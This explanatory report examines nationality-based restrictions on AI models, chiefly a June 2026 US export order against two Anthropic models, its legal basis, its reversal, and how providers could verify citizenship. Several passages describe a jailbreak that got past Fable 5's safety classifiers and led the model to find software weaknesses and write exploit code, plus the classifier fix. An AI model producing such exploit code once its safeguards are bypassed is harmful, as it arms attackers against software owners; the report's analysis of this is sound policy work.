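# Restricting AI Systems by Nationality, and Whether China or India Would Follow

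## What nationality restrictions on AI systems are

A nationality restriction on an AI system is a rule under which a person's citizenship determines whether they may use the system or work on it. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to deny every foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order 18 days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order raised the question of whether other states would follow if one reserved its best models for its own citizens.

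A citizens-only rule lets only the restricting state's own citizens use a model, wherever they are. A matching rule is a citizens-only rule that a second state adopts in response to the first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two of the other ways states could respond. Excluded countries could push harder to build their own models, and they could make more use of models that anyone may download, many of which are Chinese.

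Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they are soon overtaken. By about September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 fourth, behind three newer models. A restriction on a named model can therefore become much less effective within months unless the government keeps extending it to the successors.

### What a state can restrict

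An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before passing goods, software or technology to foreign recipients. For an AI model, it can cover the model's weights, use of the model over the internet, or work on the model by the developer's own staff.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without its developer. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Restricting weights by nationality requires keeping them secret. Publishing them more or less ends that control, because the developer can't recall the copies or find out who is running them.

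Most users of the leading American models have hosted access, which means they never handle the model's weights. They send a request through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API), and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The provider can cut this off at any moment, which is why Anthropic could announce the shutdown of both models on the day the order arrived. Deciding who counts as a user is harder. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company may have built a model into its internal tools, or into automated agents that call the API on their own. A foreign employee can then use a restricted model without logging in to it.

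Hosted access also lets a rival copy part of a stronger model's ability without seeing its weights. With an account and enough questions, the rival can collect the model's outputs and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. This appeals most to developers who are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

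Employees pose a different problem because their jobs may give them access to the weights, source code and unreleased versions. Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's country. The June order expressly covered Anthropic's foreign staff. *Banned From the Future* (Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov, Verfassungsblog, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese or Indian engineer who had helped to build the models and could no longer use them.

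### Four tests for who may use a model

Every rule needs a test, based on some fact about the user, to determine whether the provider allows a request. Governments and companies have so far used the user's location and citizenship, who owns the user's company, and the result of a vetting process.

OpenAI's block on China is the standard example of a location test. The company had never supported use from mainland China, but many developers there reached its models anyway. In June 2024 it told them it would start blocking their API traffic, from 9 July according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* listed Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other unsupported places. A location test ignores nationality, so it blocks an American visiting Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen living in London.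 OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* warns account holders that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported region. Users can get around the test by disguising their location. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that many developers in China used virtual private networks, which make traffic appear to come from another country.

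The June 2026 order applied a citizenship test. It barred access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American in Shanghai would pass this test and a Chinese citizen in California would fail it, the reverse of a location test. It is also the only one of the four that requires information most providers have never collected. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

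Abiri and Kochenov think citizenship is a very bad guide to who is dangerous. They argue that a malicious American can misuse a model that finds software flaws as easily as a foreigner can, while a French safety researcher in Anthropic's offices threatens nobody. Their argument seems right against a rule meant to stop individual misuse, but it is weaker against one meant to keep a capability from a rival government, which may be able to pressure its citizens abroad. A rule with that second aim would, however, single out the rival state's nationals, and the June order treated Britons and Indians the same as Chinese citizens.

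Anthropic had already written a rule aimed at pressure from a rival government, but it applied to companies rather than people. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred organisations controlled by owners from places where it does not sell, including China, regardless of where the organisations operate. The bar includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. For example, if a Beijing company wholly owns a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a Californian firm, the Californian firm loses access. If the stake were 40%, the firm would fall below the 50% threshold, but the broader wording about control could still bar it.

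Anthropic gave two reasons for banning China-controlled firms. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Chinese groups had been using subsidiaries abroad to get around its location block, which could let them distil its models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first public one of its kind from a major US AI company and said it could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue.

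Under a vetting test, the provider examines each applicant. OpenAI began using one for cybersecurity work in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) called the scheme an "identity and trust-based framework". It was meant to solve a problem with requests to find weak points in code, which read the same whether they come from the code's owner or a thief. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from limiting what models can do to checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

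By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's scheme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with defensive security work. Adults may apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is open only to organisations, and a commercial contract does not guarantee access to either. Applicants who fail the vetting keep the ordinary model with its standard safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 more tightly, releasing it only to a small group of trusted partners.

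Of these examples, only the citizenship test came from a government. The others are rules that companies set for their own services and can change without legislation. China's draft export controls of October 2026 differ from all four because they apply based on the transfer of technology, not the user's citizenship.

### One engineer under all four tests

Take an Indian citizen who works as a software engineer in California, for a firm that a Chinese company wholly owns.

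She passes the location test, because her requests come from the United States. Her passport and her employer play no part in it.

An Indian citizen who lives in California and works for a Chinese company fails the citizenship test the United States used in June, because the test does not count residence. The result depends on which country sets the rule. An Indian citizens-only rule would let her use an Indian model from California, while a Chinese one would bar her from a Chinese model even though she works for a Chinese company.

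Under Anthropic's ownership test, her firm may not use Claude, so neither she nor her American colleague, who would have passed the citizenship test, has access at work. The rule covers companies and organisations. As worded, it would still let her hold a private account at home, though using that account for the firm's work would presumably defeat the rule's purpose.

It is unclear whether she would pass the vetting test. She could apply for Daybreak Blue in her own name, but her firm would have to apply for Red. The factors OpenAI mentions include proof of identity, the intended use, and "risk considerations". Nationality is not listed, but that wording would allow OpenAI to count Chinese ownership as a risk.

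Her result on each test also depends on different circumstances. If she spent a week at the parent company's office in Shanghai, she would lose access under the location test, but her results on the other three would stay the same. If an American buyer took over the firm, its ownership would no longer block her access, but she would still be a foreign national. A provider can also combine tests. Anthropic applies its location and ownership rules together, and while the June order was in force, a user would have had to pass the citizenship test as well.

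### Where the United States, China and India stand

A state can withhold only the AI systems that its own developers have built and not yet given away. At the end of 2026, the three countries differed widely in how much they could withhold.

The United States leads in AI capability. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025, where the data stop, came from an American developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the frontier in late November as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies mostly keep their model weights private and sell hosted access, so a government that wants to restrict the best American models has only a few firms to deal with, and those firms can cut users off.

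China has dozens of AI developers, while the United States has a handful. Gul's list includes technology groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, as well as a food-delivery company, Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Many of these developers publish their models' weights, and a later rule could not recall the copies foreigners already hold.

How far China trails is a matter of dispute, partly because the estimates measure different things:

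- Epoch AI's index showed Chinese models an average of seven months behind since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported, had estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models from any country.
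- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, gave the difference in performance as around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

A small difference in score can correspond to a lag of several months, so the last figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others, even though it sounds like near parity. In a separate 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points on its index, which it equated with four months. The best models of late 2025 scored a little over 150 on that index, so eight points is about 5 percent of their score.

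Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unsettled these estimates in July 2026 when it released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked third in the world, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten both in one set of coding tests. The headline overstated Kimi K3's standing. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes, found that it did significantly worse than the leading American models at cybersecurity tasks, the kind of ability that had led to the June order. By about September, the best American models scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while the best Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, scored 44. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models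 may fall behind* (2026) described a lag that could reach nine months and blamed export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. A fair reading of this evidence is that Chinese models are between four and nine months behind, with the wider gap in cybersecurity.

India builds its own models but has none at the frontier. On 22 November 2026 the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI released a new version of its 105-billion-parameter model, with open weights. Kanchwala reported in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model, Claims Google-Level Performance* that it averaged 73.9 on eight benchmarks, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. That is a good result for a small, cheap model. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card. Four days later the government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model from one of the first four teams it had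 chosen to build national models. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), its designers concentrated on Indian languages and on running the model at low cost, even on laptops and phones.

Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam intends to build a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. In the meantime, it is also starting a business hosting other developers' open-weight models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan noted in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* that several of those models come from China.

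## The US order of June 2026: how it worked and why it ended

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Some accounts date Mythos 5 to April, but that date probably refers to the preview version of Mythos. Chow (2026) noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that partners received the preview two months before the June release.

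Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The White House heard about the jailbreak, and David Sacks, its former AI adviser, later said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who also described a failed attempt to get the release paused.

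The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest, so it shut off both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

The two models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

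The model with fewer safeguards returned first, probably because Commerce could check a list of about a hundred organisations, while nobody could check every member of the public who used Fable 5. For staff at the approved organisations, vetting had replaced the citizenship test, so their nationality no longer mattered.

A third letter, dated 30 June and addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, ended the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its statement that a licence was "no longer required", even for foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July.

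### What the letter required

For the first four days, the public knew the order mainly from Anthropic's summary, although a US official had confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent a letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints the central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

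The order was a licence requirement, not an outright ban, so Anthropic could in principle have asked for permission to serve its foreign users. But it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and could hardly have sought individual licences for all the foreigners among them.

The letter did not cover permanent residents, so it restricted fewer people than a citizens-only rule would have. Anthropic's summary referred to any "foreign national", which ordinarily means every non-citizen. But Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which under the export regulations excludes lawful permanent residents as well as citizens, and includes companies incorporated abroad. An Indian engineer in California was therefore covered if he held a temporary work visa, but not if he held a green card.

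The order seems to have covered Americans abroad, because the letter required a licence for any destination outside the United States as well as for any foreign person. If Anthropic had let an American use the model in Shanghai, that would arguably have been an export to China. Anthropic's summary mentioned only nationality, and because the model was shut down worldwide, nobody had to settle whether Americans abroad were covered.

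### How one letter can create a licence requirement

The statute behind the order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually puts a type of item on a published control list, and every company that exports the item then faces the same requirement.

In an "is informed" letter, by contrast, BIS tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without prior public notice or comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

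These letters also get less scrutiny inside the government than applications for export licences, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need those departments' formal sign-off and that the June letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

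Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fits a worldwide restriction well. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers items that could serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the June letter applied to every country, and Harvard Law Review points out that it did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

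That part of the Act also requires interagency and public notice steps before the government identifies a technology as "emerging". On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed these steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. When Kessler testified a month later, he addressed only one of these points, saying that the law did not require the interagency review.

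The deemed export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. If Anthropic shows a controlled model's source code to an engineer in its San Francisco office who holds an Indian passport and a temporary visa, it has legally exported the code to India. If she had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the export would be to Canada, because the rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

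That detail often decides whether an employer needs a licence, since many technologies require one only for some countries. It made no difference in June because Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination. Canadian and Chinese employees were therefore in the same position.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The deemed export rule applies only if someone receives "technology", and it is unclear whether a user of a hosted model does. Rozenshtein addresses this by considering the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model separately.

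The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A control on them would apply to foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them, but not to its customers. Rozenshtein warns that even this could backfire by locking out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the flaw.

Hosted access is much harder to fit into the law. Harvard Law Review argues that it reveals none of the model's weights, architecture or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If the same reasoning holds for AI models, Commerce had no authority over most foreign users inside the United States. For users abroad, Commerce would not need the deemed export rule, but it would still have to show that Anthropic had sent something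 controlled out of the country even though the weights had not moved.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, and so might give away the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code.

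The analogy is imperfect because distillation works, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using it against the company. But a distiller gets a new model that imitates the original, without getting the original's weights or code. Calling that a release of the original's technology stretches the current regulations.

Commerce could have tried to control the models' answers instead. The regulations count information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as "technology", and a model's answer might contain such information. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. That user clearly receives something. But this theory supports controls on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter covered two entire models, whatever people asked them. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would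 need a precautionary justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt.

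According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could also plausibly have relied on the regulations' exemption for software that its owner has already disseminated widely. This defence seems to conflict with the argument about access, because if customers never receive the model, it is hard to see how Anthropic has disseminated it to them.

Sanctions law may not be a better basis. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. War on the Rocks also calls the legal position unsettled. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible at first sight, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Now that the text is available, the case against that authority looks stronger, at least where ordinary users are concerned.

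### The government's case, and where the nationality test came from

The case for the order rests on caution. As the export lawyer Loveless describes it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the safe course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and described the order as a reluctant last resort. When a congresswoman asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

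The administration also had some support from the other party. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning, according to Steptoe. But a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos protested in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its staff ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim fairly easy to check. If the claim is right, foreigners could have got from a Chinese model anything this particular jailbreak offered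 them.

Officials may have worried more broadly that a person who got past the safeguards once could go on to reach the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic denied that the technique exposed any of those abilities, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence either way. Kessler told the committee that CAISI, the government's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment does not rule out a dangerous gap, but it makes the case for an emergency order harder to follow.

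Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June order. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak, but cautions that this claim depends on anonymous sources.

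None of these explanations depends on the administration wanting to reserve the best AI for Americans. A nationality rule is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since Americans can use the jailbreak too. Commerce probably wanted the model withdrawn and restricted it by nationality because the only law it had available was export law, which governs what passes to foreigners. Sacks's account supports this reading, since he says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it from everyone. Commerce also let foreigners back in after the company repaired the flaw. The June order is therefore a weak precedent for a deliberate citizens-only policy, although a foreign government that lost access overnight had little reason to care about the motive.

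### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but one of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

Legion's case shows how a nationality rule can hurt an American business. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed staff in Canada, who would have remained without access even if Anthropic had managed to restore the model for Americans alone. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers statute, and also cited the ban on controlling informational materials.

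Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. The court therefore never ruled on whether Commerce may treat access to a hosted model as an export, and the department could try the same theory again. Diana Shutzer, Legion's lawyer at the firm, said that until there are clear rules, every company building on American AI faces the same threat of sudden disruption.

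### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick attached conditions to the lifting of the order. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had to find and deal with security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help to write standards for later models.

The technical fix was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

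Anthropic's other commitments concern future models. When a model advances the frontier in an area that matters for national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will help them. The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised a "significant" amount of computing power for government tests and research teams for joint work on security.

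Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it took an attacker further beyond what existing tools allow, helped with more kinds of attack, or was easier to find and use. Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

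Anthropic did not concede that the flaw had been serious, and its published commitments do not give the government a veto over releases. The commitments build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation over testing and differ mostly in scale. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic also revised its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply with such an order in future.

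It is uncertain how much these promises contributed to the reversal. The official explanation, given in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, was that the talks had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved users. Several news outlets instead cited industry criticism and concern that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was out of use. The Next Web presents this as analysis, not established fact. Anthropic had its own reasons to settle. Bove notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have welcomed a government that could turn off its main product.

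### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Much of what Anthropic promised matches Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, the week before the launch. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

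The scheme is voluntary, and Section 3(c) of the executive order rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence or for advance approval of new models. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two new models. This did not strictly contradict Section 3(c), which limits only what the order itself authorises, but it showed developers what might happen if they refused a voluntary request. Kessler made a similar point in July, when he told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies ignored the voluntary route.

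OpenAI soon faced this pressure too. In late June the administration asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Axios added that OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable. The reports describe a request without an export order, and the first users were to be approved organisations rather than Americans in general. The government thus got a restricted release without basing access on citizenship.

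### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The United States had once tried to write a general export rule for AI models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also put model weights on the control list for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule covered the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It also covered some weights that foreign developers produced abroad with chips made using American technology.

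The 2025 rule's licence requirement was worldwide, with an exception for exports to 18 allies and partners, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The June 2026 order had no such exception. The 2025 rule also restricted less than the June order, as it did not cover ordinary hosted access. Any developer could work out from the 2025 rule's threshold whether its model was covered.

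Accounts differ on when the rule ended. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review gives May 2025. According to the fuller sequence in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it, including the category for model weights, until 19 November 2026. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a category for weights that his department had said it would not enforce.

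### What the government can do in December 2026

Since November the control list has had no category for the weights of AI models, but Commerce still has the power to send an "is informed" letter to Anthropic or anyone else. In his letter of 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change". Another order could arrive as suddenly as the last, and the company that received it would face the same unanswered question about whether access is an export.

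The voluntary framework exists, but outsiders cannot judge it. The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes a weakness of any voluntary scheme, which is that a major developer can decline to take part. It also mentions proposals in Congress to require testing of certain models before deployment. These would regulate a model's safety, regardless of who uses it.

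The newest export rule, the November one that removed the weights category, also requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing power to certain foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *News and Updates* (2026), presented this as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in a third country. The requirement does not restrict the use of a finished model such as Fable 5.

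According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It doesn't depend on any individual's nationality. A Chinese engineer at an American firm can use the data centre freely, but a Chinese-owned firm may need a licence for access even if its engineer is American. Five months after the June order, Commerce had gone back to classifying foreigners by country and company.

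## How a provider could check users' citizenship

If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users in June 2026, it might have kept Fable 5 running for most of them. To identify users by citizenship, a provider has to ask each user's citizenship, check a document and link the result to an account. It then has to extend the check to company accounts and to the cloud platforms that resell its models, and keep records that prove it complied.

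### What providers know about their users

Providers have collected little information that would help them check citizenship. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) listed a user's name, email address, phone number, payment details and the location suggested by their internet connection, but not nationality. OpenAI can know even less about a casual user. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new ChatGPT user no longer has to verify a phone number, and a developer verifies one only once, to create their first API key.

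Internet addresses, phone numbers and bank cards do not show citizenship. An internet address indicates roughly where a device is connected, and a phone number or bank card usually indicates where its owner signed up for it. A provider relying on them may well mistake an Indian student in Boston for an American, or an American teacher in Seoul for a Korean. Combining the three does not help much because they all depend on where someone lives, so they tend to be wrong about the same immigrants and citizens living abroad.

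### Asking for citizenship and checking a document

The cheapest step is to ask users their citizenship when they sign up. This would keep out foreigners who answer truthfully but do almost nothing to stop a hostile intelligence service. A false answer might still help the provider show that the user had deceived it.

A serious citizenship check needs a document. Anthropic and OpenAI already check some users' documents, but to establish their identity rather than their citizenship. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company accepts passports, driver's licences and national identity cards from most countries. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also lists residence permits and employment authorization cards, which the United States issues to noncitizens.

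Most Americans would offer a driver's licence as proof. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* pointed out that licences in most states do not record citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A provider would have to insist on a passport or a less common document, such as a naturalisation certificate. Only about half of Americans have a valid passport, and the rest would have to spend time and more than $100 to get one.

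For people who have passports, the check can be fairly strong. Modern passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which a phone can read to detect a forgery, and the provider can compare the photograph with a live selfie. But genuine applicants still fail. Anthropic lists blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults among the reasons, and it allows several attempts and offers a help form. OpenAI says its staff cannot manually override a result, and only some users can retry or appeal. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described passing each step and then being rejected with no way to retry. One complaint can't establish how common this is, but it shows that the applicant bears the consequences of a mistake.

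Dual citizenship also complicates checks, because a passport proves that a person has one citizenship but not that they lack another. An American who is also Irish could satisfy a US citizens-only rule by presenting the American passport. A rule excluding a rival state's citizens would be harder to check, because the provider would need to know about every other citizenship a person holds.

Whether permanent residents would keep access depends on the wording of the rule. The June order exempted them, so Anthropic would have had to accept green cards as well as American passports. The export regulations also exempt refugees and people granted asylum, who have different documents. A strict citizens-only rule would be simpler to check, but it would shut out people who have lived in the country for decades.

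### Linking the person to the account

A document check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it a month later. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to use one passport for many accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that, from 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's vetted cybersecurity programme had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or return to ordinary access.

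The passkey makes it much harder for a thief to take over a verified account, but it cannot stop the owner from letting somebody else use the account. More frequent selfies would reduce that risk but annoy every honest user. A few thousand security researchers may put up with such checks to get a special tool, but hundreds of millions of people using a chatbot for homework and email probably would not.

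### Company accounts and cloud resellers

Many users have no direct relationship with the provider because their employer buys access and distributes it, sometimes inside software that does not show which model is running. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the employer, not Anthropic, was responsible for the personal data in such accounts. Employers would therefore have to do most of the nationality checking. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider internal controls on the nationality of their AI users.

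An American employer already has some of this information, because it must check every new employee's right to work and record whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or neither. Contractors, overseas subsidiaries and clients are harder to check. The employer also has to give members of the same team different access. HSF Kramer warned that multinational teams with access in the United States might not be allowed to share it with foreign colleagues. Under the June order, an American and a green-card holder could have used Fable 5, but a Canadian teammate on a work visa could not. Their employer would also have needed to know whether the Canadian was allowed to edit code the model had written.

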